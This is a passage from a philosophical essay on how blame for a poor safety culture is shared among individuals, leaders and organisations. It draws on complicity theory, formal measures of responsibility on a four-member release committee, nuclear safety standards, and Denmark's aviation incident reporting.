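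A bombing raid shows how fault can become hard to locate. Suppose an air force bombs a warehouse that it mistakes for an arms depot, and kills families sheltering inside. An intelligence officer had passed on a three-week-old report, but the procedure set no limit on the age of reports. A relief agency had warned a liaison office about the families, but that office worked separately from the planners. The planner, the controller and the pilot had to coordinate, and each assumed the others had checked the target. The commander was overseeing too many raids that week to study any of them closely. Everyone has an excuse, which can make it seem that only the air force is to blame.

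Thompson's argument is a reason to look at the months before the raid. Perhaps a staff officer knew from an earlier near miss that relief agencies' warnings did not reach the planners, and had the authority to change this but did not. She did not choose the target, and may have been on leave on the day of the bombing. Her fault is that she left in place a procedure she knew could kill the wrong people.

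Lewis drew a similar distinction in criticising a writer who blamed the social "structure" when a poor woman steals a loaf to feed her children. Lewis replied that a structure cannot bear blame. He said that other people might be to blame as well as the woman, but for leaving her in desperate need rather than for the theft, and each only as far as they could have done something about it.

On this view, identifiable people can be at fault for a bad safety culture, because people maintain the rules and norms that make it up. Hasnas traces a company's ethical culture to its internal structure and to the way its senior people visibly behave. An operations director who congratulates captains on punctual departures, and never asks about skipped checks, teaches crews that punctuality matters more. A fleet manager who hears that crews often sail before anyone has looked at the doors, and does nothing,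 lets the habit continue. An investigator can date these acts and omissions, though not the culture itself.

Norms are harder to fix than rules. A manager can withdraw a bad standing order in an afternoon, but a habit of not reporting bad news may survive several honest attempts to end it. It would be unfair to blame a manager simply because the culture stayed bad, so the duty must be to make a serious effort with the means the job provides.

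On this view, people are at fault to different degrees, depending on what they knew and what they could have done. A ticket clerk who knew nothing about the ships is not at fault. A deckhand who knew about the doors but could not change the rules might be at fault for keeping quiet, if speaking up was safe. A director who had the authority to change the rules but did not know about the doors has to explain why they did not know. Thompson objects that if we hold only the organisation responsible, we either blame all its members equally or excuse them all, whatever each of them did. He objects just as strongly to the idea that everyone is responsible, because then "no one is likely to do anything about it".

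Official inquiries sometimes avoid individual fault on purpose. The commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 recommended changes to the FBI, the CIA and other institutions, but chose not to blame any individual. One of its co-chairs later said that a list of culprits "would have blown the commission apart". Because the commission had this political reason to leave names out of its report, their absence is weak evidence about whether individuals were at fault. Thompson thinks that an analysis that leaves out individual fault is an inadequate guide for later decision-makers. He argues that investigators have to identify individual errors, if only to separate them from defects in the organisation's structure.

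### A culture that every leader inherited

The duty to repair is hardest to apply when the culture is older than anyone's time in charge. Imagine a ferry line with three managing directors in ten years. The first sets a tight timetable when the ships are small and captains can see the doors from the bridge. The second buys larger ships, on which captains can't see the doors, and relies on the line's long record of safe sailings. The third removes one officer from each crew because a review found that his duties overlap with others'. All three inherit a culture in which nobody reports whether the doors are closed, and all three act reasonably before leaving. Two months after a fourth director arrives, a ship sails with its doors open and sinks.

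An individualist will probably begin by doubting that all the directors acted reasonably, since each kept the custom they had inherited. Thompson remarks that officials who say they had no choice usually mean that they did not choose their range of options. That limits their responsibility but does not remove it. He adds that people who could have corrected a defect but did not know about it usually should have known. The second director bought ships with a new blind spot, and a competent person in her position would have asked what the captain could no longer see. Her departure before the accident is no defence, because she had already failed to ask.

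Individualists disagree about how much a person must have known to be responsible. Lewis held that people are morally guilty only of conduct they themselves considered wrong. By that standard the second director, however careless, is innocent if she sincerely believed that she had done all she should. She would be guilty by Thompson's standard. The difference matters for safety culture because a bad culture tends to remove the doubts a person must have to be guilty by Lewis's standard. If Lewis is right, the people most influenced by such a culture will often be the least guilty.

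If all four directors acted reasonably, even by Thompson's standard, and nobody below them was at fault, a consistent individualist has to say that no one is to blame. Lewis accepted conclusions of this kind. In judging ordinary Germans, he wanted to allow for their tradition, outlook and environment, the difficulty of foreseeing events, and the small influence one person has under a ruthless government. He did not think this fully exonerated them, but he warned against judging how wicked people are by the size of a social evil. The same warning applies to judging blame by the number of people who drown.

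A widow may find this answer intolerable, but as List argued about the stampede, needing someone to blame does not mean that anyone is to blame. She may still have a claim to compensation. The fourth director now knows what the old arrangement can lead to, so the director has a duty to change it and will be to blame if she does not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some writers call forward-looking responsibility "remedial", because it concerns what an agent can be expected to do to put harm right and prevent it from happening again. Someone can have such a duty even if nobody was guilty. Although Lewis was hostile to the idea of collective guilt, he thought that most of our duties are to other people.

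Collectivists will say this lets the company off too easily. The company existed for the whole ten years, and it could have put together what each director knew separately: the timetable, the blind spot and the missing officer. Individualists reply that some person would have had to keep those records and read them. If that was somebody's job, there is somebody to blame, and if nobody had any reason to do it, it is hard to see what the company did wrong.

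I find this reply convincing where the job existed.

This view is less convincing for a company like the Herald's owners, where nobody was responsible for safety as a whole and every manager could assume that noticing the gap was someone else's job. An individualist would then look at the people who had the authority to give someone that responsibility and enough information to see that the company needed it. A large company usually has several such people, and they seldom have equal power.

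## The view that responsibility comes in degrees that follow authority

On the view that responsibility follows authority, everyone who contributed to a harm is responsible to some degree, and the degree rises with the power their position gives them to decide, to stop others or to change the rules. Suppose a ferry line has nobody in charge of safety. The managing director could create the post tomorrow, the operations director could ask for it at the next board meeting, and a captain could write a letter that might go unread. If all three notice the problem and do nothing, all three are at fault, but few people would blame them equally, and the obvious way to rank them is by authority.

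Individualists and collectivists can both accept that responsibility comes in degrees that follow authority. An individualist can use this view to rank the people she blames, and a collectivist can use it to work out how much responsibility the members bear in addition to the company's. It is hard to say what the degree measures, because authority usually, but not always, comes with knowledge and freedom of action.

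### Feinberg on shared faults and unequal parts

The American legal philosopher Joel Feinberg, in *Collective Responsibility* (1968), describes a man who drinks at a party, drives home fast and hits a pedestrian. Many other people drink and drive as he did, and only luck has kept them from hitting someone. Feinberg concludes that the driver is to blame for more than the others are, because he caused the injury, but that he is not necessarily more to blame.

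One person can be more responsible than another by answering for more harm or by having a worse fault. If eight captains in a fleet habitually sail without asking whether the doors are shut and one ship sinks, all eight have the same fault, but only one has deaths to answer for. A director whose timetable governs all eight ships may answer for more harm than any captain, even if one lazy captain has a worse fault than the director.

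Feinberg then considers people who contribute to a single wrong in different ways. Two men plan a bank robbery. A respected friend approves the plan, someone else lends them guns, and they hire a driver. After the robbery, the driver's uncle shelters them on his farm and congratulates them. One neighbour finds out, disapproves and does nothing, while another takes a bribe to keep quiet. An old acquaintance saw the robbers enter the bank with bulging pockets but did not want to get involved. Under the law Feinberg describes, everyone from the robbers to the uncle is guilty of the robbery in some capacity. The two neighbours are guilty of lesser offences, and the acquaintance has committed no offence. Feinberg would still blame the acquaintance morally, though less than the others.

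Feinberg compares people's responsibility by how much initiative each showed, how difficult or crucial each person's task was, how much authority each had and what share of the profit each took. He warns that these factors have no common unit, so nobody can settle the comparison mathematically, though common sense gives rough answers. In a ferry company, the manager who first suggests shorter stops in port shows the initiative, the board that approves them has the authority, the seaman at the doors has the crucial task, and the shareholders take the profit. Anyone who ranks these people by authority alone needs a reason to put it ahead of the other factors.

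Feinberg also considers harm that arises from a feature of a shared culture. His example is the everyday violence, up to lynching, by which white people in the American South kept black people at the bottom of society. He guesses that 99 per cent of white Southerners fully approved of the system. He is willing to hold every white Southerner responsible except outcasts, and he takes respect and material comfort as evidence that a person was not an outcast.

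A careless safety culture is a far smaller evil, but it also consists of customs that most members follow. Feinberg's test suggests that someone who has prospered in a company for twenty years has probably gone along with its customs. Prospering is weak evidence, since a company may promote a brilliant engineer who has always fought its habits. Feinberg also requires, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that members self-consciously accept the cultural feature or take part in it. Crews who all know that a late departure counts as worse than an unchecked door meet that condition. It is much less clear that ships' masters do if the danger has never occurred to them.

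### Ways of being complicit

Complicity means contributing to somebody else's wrongdoing. In *Legal versus Moral Complicity*, the American philosopher Gregory Mellema (2011) uses Thomas Aquinas's list of nine ways to be complicit. A person can order the wrong, advise it, consent to it, encourage it, join in, or cover for the wrongdoer afterwards. The other three ways are forms of inaction, which are staying silent, failing to prevent the wrong, and failing to denounce it.

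Applied to a company, the list helps to explain why authority matters, since a person with more authority has more ways of being complicit. Anyone can give bad advice or join in, but only someone with authority can command. Consent counts for most when it comes from the person whose refusal would have stopped the wrong. Failing to prevent a wrong is a serious charge against a fleet manager who could have kept the ship in port, but a weak one against a ticket clerk.

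Mellema stresses that moral complicity reaches further than legal complicity. In one Michigan case, a woman knew for months that her brother planned to hurt a man, whom he then murdered. Her silence did not make her an accomplice under American law, and the court jailed her only for giving her brother a mobile phone afterwards. Mellema thinks her silence was enough to make her morally complicit. He also holds that approving silence is worse, other things being equal, than silence that comes from fear or indifference. By that standard, a manager who keeps quiet about a skipped check because it saves him ten minutes is more to blame than a deckhand who keeps quiet because he is afraid.

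People in an organisation may be complicit in harm that nobody meant to cause. Mellema cites *State v. McVay*, in which a man who knew that a boiler was defective encouraged someone else to fire it up. The boiler exploded and killed a person nearby. The court treated the man as complicit in manslaughter because he had been reckless, although he had neither intended nor expected the explosion.

Complicity after the event is more doubtful. A reviewer of Mellema's later book, *Complicity and Moral Accountability*, objects that nobody can contribute to a wrong that is already over, and that someone who covers up a crime contributes instead to a second wrong, the escape from justice. This makes cover-ups in companies look worse, because a manager who suppresses a report of a near miss may be contributing to a later accident, even though he had no part in the near miss.

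### A formula for degrees of complicity

The most explicit attempt to grade complicity comes from an aid doctor and a philosopher, Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin (2013), in *On Complicity and Compromise*. They make blame for complicity depend on four factors. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, an online guide to the book, writes out their formula, which in words is:

blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

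Badness is how wrong the main act was. Responsibility depends on whether the helper acted voluntarily, knew she was contributing, and knew the main act was wrong. Contribution covers how essential her help was, how close it was to the harm in the causal chain, whether she could reverse it, and what part she played in the planning. Shared purpose is how far she wanted what the wrongdoer wanted.

Responsibility multiplies both halves of the formula, so if it is zero, the blame is zero. A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint is complicit but blameless. Someone can still be to blame without a shared purpose, which matters in cases of carelessness because hardly anyone at a ferry company wants a ship to sink.

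Invented numbers can illustrate how the first half works. If the badness of sending out an unsafe ship is 1 and shared purpose is 0, an operations director who acts freely and knows that crews are skipping checks to keep to his timetable might get 0.8 for responsibility and 0.5 for contribution, so his blame is 0.4. A deckhand who saw the open doors but feared for his job might get 0.3 and 0.1, so his blame is 0.03. The deckhand is about a third as responsible as the director and contributed a fifth as much, but he has less than a tenth of the blame because the factors multiply. Nobody can measure these quantities to one decimal place, and Feinberg would say that nobody should try. The multiplication is useful because it lets one strong excuse outweigh everything else.

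The second half is less convincing because, as written, the blame it adds for sharing a wrongdoer's purpose does not depend on how bad the main act was. Sharing a petty thief's purpose adds as much blame as sharing a murderer's.

Lepora and Goodin's formula does not include authority as a factor. Authority affects responsibility only through the other factors, because people who give orders usually contribute more, know more and act more freely than people who take them. If Lepora and Goodin are right, authority is a good sign of responsibility in most cases but does not add to it directly. Under their formula, a powerful person who lacks the knowledge or the freedom is less to blame.

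The formula grades only people who help with a wrong. In Lepora and Goodin's précis of the book, *On complicity and compromise* (2017), those who literally cooperate in a wrong are "co-principals", each of whom bears full responsibility for what follows. The online guide counts a gang's lookout and getaway driver as co-principals. Two directors who together decide to sail with too few officers would likewise both be fully responsible, even if one of them is the chairman. So before grading anyone, an investigator has to decide whether the people involved were partners or helpers. This is often unclear in careless organisations, because there was no common plan to do anything wrong.

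### Why authority usually raises responsibility

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility* holds that leaders should normally bear more responsibility than followers. Most of the reasons come from the conditions for blame set out earlier.

Responsibility follows authority partly because authority brings control. People are to blame only if they had a reasonable alternative, and authority makes alternatives easier to take. A director can require a report on the doors by sending a memo, whereas a seaman who wants the same result may have to refuse to sail. Olle Blomberg argues that a man who deliberately brings about a death through another free agent is not in itself less to blame for using an intermediary than a man who shoots the victim himself. The intermediary who pulls the trigger is presumably fully to blame as well. Blomberg's argument concerns deliberate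 killing, but a similar defence is sometimes made for directors, on the grounds that they acted only through other people who could have done otherwise. In cases of carelessness, a long chain of command can lower a director's blame, but only because it makes the result harder to foresee.

Authority also brings access to information. A director receives reports from staff and can ask for any she lacks, so "I did not know" is a weaker excuse from her than from a deckhand who has no right to see the company's accident records.

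Whoever writes the standing orders has far wider influence than a captain deciding whether one ship leaves tonight, because the orders determine what every captain will check for years, possibly long after their writer has left the company. The duty to repair bad rules, which individualists appeal to, falls mainly on people with the power to change them, because nobody else can.

The last reason is that people in authority accepted a duty when they took the post. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Jan Narveson sorts groups by whether members are free to join and free to leave, and finds that responsibility shrinks as these freedoms disappear. A company is formally voluntary in both respects, but a seaman cannot resign in the middle of a crossing, and a foreign worker may lose his visa along with his job. A director usually chose the post from several good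 options and can afford to give it up.

Accepting a post can also mean accepting liability for other people's conduct. Feinberg notes that the law makes employers pay for injuries their staff negligently cause, even when the employer chose, trained and supervised them well. The employer can better afford to pay, and the rule encourages care in deciding who does dangerous work. But Feinberg, like Lewis, denies that guilt can transfer, so we cannot infer a chief executive's degree of blame from the size of the payment.

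### Where rank and responsibility separate

Seniority is rank or standing in an organisation. It usually brings authority, so the two are easy to confuse, and people tend to use the organisation chart to decide whom to blame.

A company's chief safety adviser may have thirty years' experience and an office next to the chief executive's, yet have no power to stop anything. If she warned clearly against a release and the chief executive went ahead, she did what her post allowed. If she softened the warning to stay in favour, she is complicit through her advice. Colleagues return her calls and the press would notice her resignation, so she has better ways of objecting than a junior analyst has, and less excuse for keeping quiet. But her standing does not make her responsible for the decision in the way that a veto would.

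A junior engineer may be the only person who knows that a part will fail. He cannot stop the release, and his job description may not mention safety, but nobody else can act on the problem unless he speaks. Lepora and Goodin call a contribution essential if the wrong would not have happened without it in any suitably similar situation. If the company would certainly have fixed the part had he told them, his silence is close to essential. He has a duty to report the fault, but not to ensure that it is repaired. Once he tells his manager, the manager has a duty to act, and if the manager does nothing, the engineer may have to tell someone else.

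The opposite case is a leader who has the power to act but lacks the knowledge to use it. In *Do Doctors Have a Responsibility to Challenge the Distorting Influence of Commerce*, Stanbury, Kerridge and colleagues (2024) distinguish two kinds of ignorance among doctors in private fertility clinics that sell unproven extra treatments. A doctor who recommends a treatment without knowing that it is ineffective is wilfully ignorant if a person in that job ought to know, and has some responsibility to act. If a company has hidden the bad results where nobody could expect the doctor to find them, the ignorance is non-wilful and the doctor has an excuse. Stanbury and colleagues also consider a doctor who does not use the treatments but knows that colleagues do and says nothing. They call this acquiescence, and think it creates a responsibility to respond even though the doctor has not contributed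 to the harm.

A chief executive whose staff falsified the test results is like the doctor whom the company deceived, unless she taught them to do it. Executives who humiliate people for bringing bad news soon stop hearing any, and are then partly responsible for their own ignorance. To judge whether a leader's ignorance excuses her, an investigator should ask what happened to the last person who told her something unwelcome.

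Threats also make responsibility depend on more than rank, since they can excuse the person threatened but not the manager who made the threat. The online guide to Lepora and Goodin describes an engineer whose employer threatens to dismiss her unless she helps to build an oppressive system. Like the teller at gunpoint, she is complicit, but she risks losing her job rather than her life, and her action is still partly voluntary. Feinberg distinguishes people who help under threat from those who take bribes or are merely lazy. He adds that whether a threat excuses someone depends partly on how great the evil is and whether resisting would have reduced it.

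An excuse also does little to help the engineer while she is still deciding. The review of Mellema's book observes that people in her position want to know whether helping would be *justified*, which a promise of being excused afterwards does not tell them. She might decide to stay because she can make the system less dangerous, which is an attempt at justification, or because she has children to feed, which is closer to an excuse.

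### A release committee of four

These cases have no common scale, but the part of responsibility that comes from the power to decide can be calculated. For example, a committee might consist of a chief executive and the heads of safety, engineering and sales. It releases a product if the chief executive and at least one other member agree.

One measure of each member's power is the Shapley-Shubik index, which the game theorists Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik introduced in 1954. If the members say yes one after another, the deciding member is the one whose yes completes the agreement needed for release. A member's index is the fraction of all possible orders in which that member decides.

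Four people can speak in 24 orders. In 6 of them the chief executive speaks first. Her approval alone is not enough, so the second speaker decides, and each of the three heads is second in 2 of these orders. In the other 18, at least one head has already agreed when she speaks, so she decides. Her index is 18/24, or 3/4, and each head's is 2/24, or 1/12.

The index depends only on the voting rule. The head of sales scores 1/12 whether she votes for the product, votes against it or misses the meeting, so the index measures her authority, not her conduct. To hold people responsible for a past release, we also need to know how they voted.

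The computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern propose a measure of responsibility that takes the vote count into account in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004). A person's degree of responsibility for an outcome is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that person alone. If a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0, five other votes would have to change before any one vote decided the result, so each voter's degree is 1/6. If the candidate wins by 6 to 5, every winning vote is decisive, so each of those voters has a degree of 1. People who were not a cause of the outcome have a degree of 0.

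Now suppose all four committee members vote yes. The chief executive could have stopped the release by voting no, so her k is 0 and her degree of responsibility is 1. The head of sales would have decided the matter only if the other two heads had both voted no, so her k is 2 and her degree is 1/3. The same holds for the heads of safety and engineering.

If the head of sales votes no and the others vote yes, her degree of responsibility falls to 0 and those of the heads of safety and engineering rise to 1/2 each. Dissent should lower her responsibility, but the measure also makes the head of safety more responsible because a colleague disagreed with her, although her own vote and reasons have not changed.

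Next, the company gives the head of safety a veto. A release now needs both her agreement and the chief executive's. Because she counts as the one other member required, the remaining votes no longer matter. The chief executive and the head of safety each cast the deciding vote in half of the voting orders, and each has a degree of responsibility of 1 for any release.

The company might still want engineering and sales to have a say, and so also require a yes from at least one of them. The head of engineering then decides the outcome only when she speaks third, after the chief executive and the head of safety, which happens in 2 of the 24 orders. The head of sales also decides in 2, and the two people with vetoes decide in 10 each. If all four vote yes, the head of engineering's vote would become decisive if the head of sales switched to no, and vice versa, so these two each have a degree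 of responsibility of 1/2.

| Rule and measure | Chief executive | Head of safety | Head of engineering | Head of sales | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original rule: index | 3/4 | 1/12 | 1/12 | 1/12 | 1 |
| Original rule: degree if all vote yes | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2 |
| Safety veto: index | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Safety veto: degree if all vote yes | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Safety veto and one more vote: index | 5/12 | 5/12 | 1/12 | 1/12 | 1 |
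| Safety veto and one more vote: degree if all vote yes | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3 |

The simple veto raises the head of safety's index from 1/12 to 1/2 and triples her degree of responsibility for a unanimous release. The chief executive's index falls by a third, but her degree of responsibility stays the same because she could stop the release both before and after the change.

The zeros are harder to accept. Under the simple veto, a head of sales who votes eagerly for a dangerous product has no responsibility for its release on either measure. Lepora and Goodin would largely agree, provided that her eagerness influenced nobody, because they do not count involvement that could not have had any effect as complicity. Mellema disagrees, arguing that someone who tries to help a wrong succeed can be complicit even if the help makes no difference. He cites a New Zealand man who set out to act as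 lookout for two robbers and arrived after the robbery was over, but whom the court still considered complicit. Mellema's view seems better for judging the head of sales as a person, while Lepora and Goodin's seems better for deciding what she did to the customers.

### Why the shares need not add up to one

The index always totals 1, because every order has exactly one deciding member. Chockler and Halpern's degrees don't have to total 1, and here they total 2 under the first two rules and 3 under the last. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014), which later restated the definition, notes that the degree "does not act like probability at all", although it lies between 0 and 1.

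The totals look strange only if responsibility for an outcome is a fixed quantity, so that giving one person more leaves less for the rest. Philosophers call this assumption the pie fallacy. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Michael Zimmerman's argument against it, in which several people push a boulder off a cliff onto a vehicle. If they were dividing a fixed amount of responsibility, each could become less responsible by inviting more friends to push. Zimmerman finds this absurd and holds every participant fully responsible, with exceptions such as a teenager the others forced to join in.

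Someone can deny that there is a finite amount of responsibility to distribute without accepting Zimmerman's equal shares. The encyclopedia does so, and allows the size of a group to matter where it changes what each person contributed. Suppose two people pushed a boulder when one push would have been enough to send it over. The second person does not seem to reduce the first person's responsibility, because the first did everything needed. If the boulder was so heavy that it needed both of them, it is more plausible that each did only part of the work.

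Chockler and Halpern's measure gives the reverse of the intuitive result about the boulder. It assigns each person 1/2 if either push was enough, because one other thing must change before a given push is decisive, and 1 if both pushes were necessary. The results differ because the measure depends on whether a person could have prevented the outcome, while the intuition depends on how much of it the person brought about. Sara Bernstein argues in *Causal Proportions and Moral Responsibility* that the leading theories of causation cannot capture the causal differences that matter when we judge people's contributions. The boulder case supports her, at least against deriving degrees of blame directly from a causal model.

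The ability to prevent harm is often a useful measure of responsibility for safety in organisations, because it shows who could have said no. It also explains why giving the head of safety a veto does not relieve the chief executive of responsibility. Both can then stop a dangerous release, so both have a duty to do so.

The pie fallacy may come partly from how compensation works. If a passenger's injuries cost her £100,000, she should normally receive £100,000 once, so the more one defendant pays, the less the others have to pay. Blame has no fixed total to share out, because what a person deserves depends on what she did, what she knew and what she could have done. Other people can change those facts, for instance by lying to her, but they cannot reduce her blame merely by being blameworthy too.

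### What the calculations leave out

Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that their definitions ignore a person's intentions and alternatives, both of which moral judgment needs. They account for knowledge with a second measure, called the degree of blame. This is a person's *expected* degree of responsibility, given what she believed before acting or, where a court would ask this, what she ought to have believed. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, and only one has live bullets, though nobody knows which. That marksman has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

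Suppose the head of sales votes yes in a secret ballot under the committee's original rule. She is sure that the chief executive will vote yes, and thinks the other two heads are each as likely to vote yes as no. There is a 1/4 chance that both vote yes, in which case her degree of responsibility for the release is 1/3. There is a 1/2 chance that exactly one does, making it 1/2, and a 1/4 chance that neither does, making it 1. Her expected degree of responsibility is therefore 1/12 + 1/4 + 1/4, or 7/12. It stays at 7/12 however her colleagues actually vote, which removes the odd result that a colleague's dissent makes her more to blame.

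Now suppose the outcome is the release of a faulty product. If the head of sales thinks there is a 1 in 10 chance of a fault, her degree of blame is 7/120. If the head of engineering has the same expectations about the votes but knows the product is faulty, his is 7/12, ten times as much for the same vote. The chief executive has most of the power on the committee, but if her staff have convinced her that the chance of a fault is 1 in 1,000, her degree of blame cannot exceed 1/1,000 unless she ought to have known better.

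Neither the index nor the degrees of responsibility account for pressure. The chief executive formally needs one other vote, but if she can dismiss all three heads and they know it, she can probably get that vote whenever she likes, and her true power is close to 1. A veto is just as vulnerable to pressure if its holder can lose her job for using it.

The measures also start too late, when the members vote. Whoever sets the agenda can hold the vote before the test results arrive, or ask whether to release on Monday or Thursday when the real question is whether to release at all. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, discuss a related weakness of formal models, the Queen of England problem. Someone promises to water a neighbour's plant but forgets, and the plant dies. The Queen of England did not water it either, but she escapes responsibility in the model because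 the modeller left her out. Braham and van Hees admit that this choice is not neutral. A model of the four-person release committee likewise leaves out the board members who wrote the voting rule and the engineer who knows about the fault but has no vote.

The largest omission is influence over culture. A chief executive who meets every doubt with sarcasm affects hundreds of later votes, but counting deciding votes leaves out that effect. Such influence follows authority only loosely. On a ship, the young seamen may copy a veteran bosun who has never sat on a committee, and he may have more influence than any director ashore on whether they check the doors on a cold night.

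## Why safety specialists assign safety culture to everyone

Safety specialists usually treat safety culture as the responsibility of everyone in an organisation, from the directors to the veteran bosun whose habits the young seamen copy. They are mostly talking about forward-looking duties, and they do not give everyone the same ones. Thompson's objections would apply if they meant instead that everyone is equally to blame after an accident.

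### Duties at each level

INSAG-4, the IAEA report that defined safety culture, describes the framework in which people work as "the responsibility of the management hierarchy" and gives staff at all levels the task of responding to it well. It sets out duties for policy makers, managers and individuals. These duties were written for nuclear plants, but most would also suit a ferry line.

| Level | Main duties in INSAG-4 | A possible equivalent on a ferry line |
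|---|---|---|
| Policy makers | Declare that safety overrides production, draw clear lines of authority, provide enough staff and money, review safety regularly | The directors tell captains in writing that they may sail late for the sake of a check |
| Managers | Define each job, train people, check their work, reward safe conduct and not output alone | The fleet manager requires a report on the doors and pays no bonus for punctuality alone |
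| Individuals | Question the task, work carefully, pass on information | A seaman reports that the doors were still open when he came on deck |

Individuals have a duty to do much more than obey instructions. Before starting a task, people should ask what could go wrong, what they would do if it did, and what their colleagues are responsible for. A seaman on the Herald who had asked about his colleagues' responsibilities might have noticed how much depended on one man being awake.

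The group did not want the safety of the plant itself to be a shared task. The company operating a plant has "full and formal responsibility" for its safety, and the plant manager has delegated authority. Managers should also compare everyone's job definitions to make sure there are no gaps, overlaps or "problems of shared responsibilities". The Herald's owners would have failed this check because they had made nobody responsible for safety as a whole.

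Later IAEA standards also assign responsibility for safety to a specific party, while giving people at every level duties towards safety culture. The agency's safety principles place the prime responsibility for safety on whoever runs the facility, normally the licence holder. They also call for commitment to safety culture from "the leadership, the management and personnel at all levels", as quoted in training slides by Monica Haage of the IAEA. The agency's 2016 management requirements call on senior managers to foster the culture, and a draft guide to those requirements (IAEA, 2025) still covers responsibility for safety in a separate section.

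Canada's energy regulator divides responsibility in a similar way. According to the Canada Energy Regulator's *Safety Culture Defence*, a well-led company names an accountable officer who controls staff and money. *Safety Culture Defence* from its predecessor, the National Energy Board, adds that employees should raise safety concerns whatever their position, and that companies should hold employees accountable for their commitment to safety. It also recommends encouraging informal leaders, who on a ship would include the bosun, to promote safety.

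### Why culture has no single owner

Safety specialists assign safety culture to everyone partly because a culture consists largely of many people's habits. A safety director cannot be on every ship when a tired crew decides whether to check the doors, so the crew maintains the habit or lets it lapse.

No one can create a safety culture by ordering people to have one. A captain can order a seaman to look at the doors and can find out whether he did. But if the captain orders him to be curious about what else might be wrong, the seaman can comply by asking a few routine questions and ignoring the answers. Managers can encourage curiosity, for instance by thanking people who delay a departure for good reason, but the seaman still has to be curious himself.

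Specialists also worry that if one person owns safety culture, everyone else will stop caring about it. If a ferry line appointed a director of safety culture, the fleet manager might start to regard skipped checks as the director's problem. Thompson makes a very similar prediction about organisations in which everyone is responsible. So the worry counts against any arrangement that lets people assume somebody else is dealing with the danger.

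Some organisations seem to avoid both problems. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) draws lessons for AI from industrial disasters and from research on "high-reliability organisations", which run dangerous technology with few accidents. These organisations spread safety duties widely but make clear who is accountable for each decision. They may also let duties overlap so that people can check one another's work, although this creates new coordination problems. However, researchers picked these organisations for their good records. To show that the division of duties produced those records, they would also have to find out how often organisations with the same division had serious accidents.

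### How blame can interfere with learning

A second argument is that safety depends on people reporting their mistakes. Companies can learn from near misses without suffering an accident, because near misses leave, as the American air safety official Bobbie Allen put it in 1966, "a live crew and an intact aircraft to tell the story". The people who know most about a near miss are usually those who made the mistake. If the company punishes them for it, they and all their colleagues have a good reason to keep quiet. INSAG-4 therefore asks managers to treat errors mainly as a source of experience, and to avoid sanctions that would encourage people to hide them.

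The British psychologist James Reason distinguished active failures, which people commit at the point where the harm occurs, from latent conditions, which may have existed for years. On the Herald, the assistant bosun's sleep was an active failure, and the practice of sailing without a report on the doors was a latent condition. Dismissing the assistant bosun would have left the next crew with the same practice. Reason compared an organisation's defences to slices of Swiss cheese, and said an accident happens when the holes line up. Kroll and colleagues object that this model treats failure as random. A tight timetable can rush the seaman, the officer and the captain on the same evening, weakening every defence at once.

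The American engineer Nancy Leveson puts even more weight on people's surroundings. One of her lessons is that operator error "is a product of the environment in which it occurs", and *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies this lesson to AI. In 2016, for example, a Tesla on Autopilot failed to brake for a truck crossing a Florida highway, and the Tesla's driver was killed. Tesla stressed that drivers had to stay attentive. Federal investigators accepted that both drivers had made errors, but also found that the car's design had allowed the Tesla's driver to disengage for long periods. Telling drivers to pay attention is unlikely to help much if the car makes it easy to disengage.

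Sidney Dekker, who writes on accidents and human error, adds that investigators suffer from hindsight bias. Because they know the outcome, they concentrate on what the operator did wrong and overlook why it seemed sensible at the time. An open door that looks like an obvious danger in a report on a sunken ship looked different to captains who had sailed hundreds of times without trouble. Dekker also argues that prosecutions discourage professionals from reporting what they know and from cooperating with safety investigations.

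These arguments are good reasons to investigate beyond the nearest operator, but weaker reasons to blame no one. A fleet manager's environment also includes the directors' timetable, and the directors have owners and competitors to think about. If people's environments always excused them, the excuse would cover everyone in the company and people outside it. Leveson's lesson is about preventing errors, so it does not require excusing everyone. A company can redesign a job so that fewer people fail at it and still blame someone who failed through indifference.

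Just culture is an attempt to keep people reporting safety problems without giving up blame entirely. People can report honest mistakes without punishment, but reckless acts remain punishable. Traficom's *Just culture*, guidance from Finland's transport regulator, forbids organisations to penalise or discriminate against people for reporting safety problems as the rules require. The protection does not cover anyone who intentionally breaks the rules, or anyone who clearly and gravely ignores an obvious risk, seriously neglects the care the job requires and predictably causes damage or serious danger.

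This line is hard to apply in the companies that most need it. If every crew skips the check on the doors, each crew is intentionally breaking a rule, and punishing the one whose ship sinks would mostly punish bad luck. Reason recommended a substitution test, which asks whether someone else with similar training would probably have done the same thing in the same position. The test protects an ordinary seaman from unfair blame. But in a careless company the answer is nearly always yes, because everybody acts carelessly. The managers who let the habit form should therefore be compared with competent managers elsewhere, rather than with colleagues who also tolerated it.

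### Incident reports in Denmark

Denmark offers some evidence on whether people report more when reporting is safe. In 1997 the freedom of information law required its aviation authority to reveal the contents of incident reports. Airlines and other operators complained, and accident investigators stopped giving the authority supplementary information. By 1998 the number of reports was half its 1996 level, according to Denmark's Civil Aviation Administration (2007).

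Denmark's parliament unanimously changed the law in 2001. From that August, reporting was compulsory, the authority could not disclose reports, and prosecutors could not use them against the people who filed them. SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* explains that breaching a report's confidentiality also became an offence. After two years, Denmark told ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, that the results showed "a clear improvement in reporting".

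The improvement is probably real, but it is hard to say how much of it came from removing punishment. Parliament made reporting compulsory, confidential and safe from prosecution all at once, and any of the three changes could have increased the number of reports. The earlier fall followed publicity rather than a new penalty, which suggests that confidentiality mattered a good deal.

The size of any improvement also depends on the starting year. In an invented example, the authority receives 200 reports in 1996, 100 a year from 1998 until the reform, and 200 a year afterwards. Reporting has doubled since the reform but has only returned to its 1996 level. The authority that claimed an improvement in Denmark had also campaigned for the new law.

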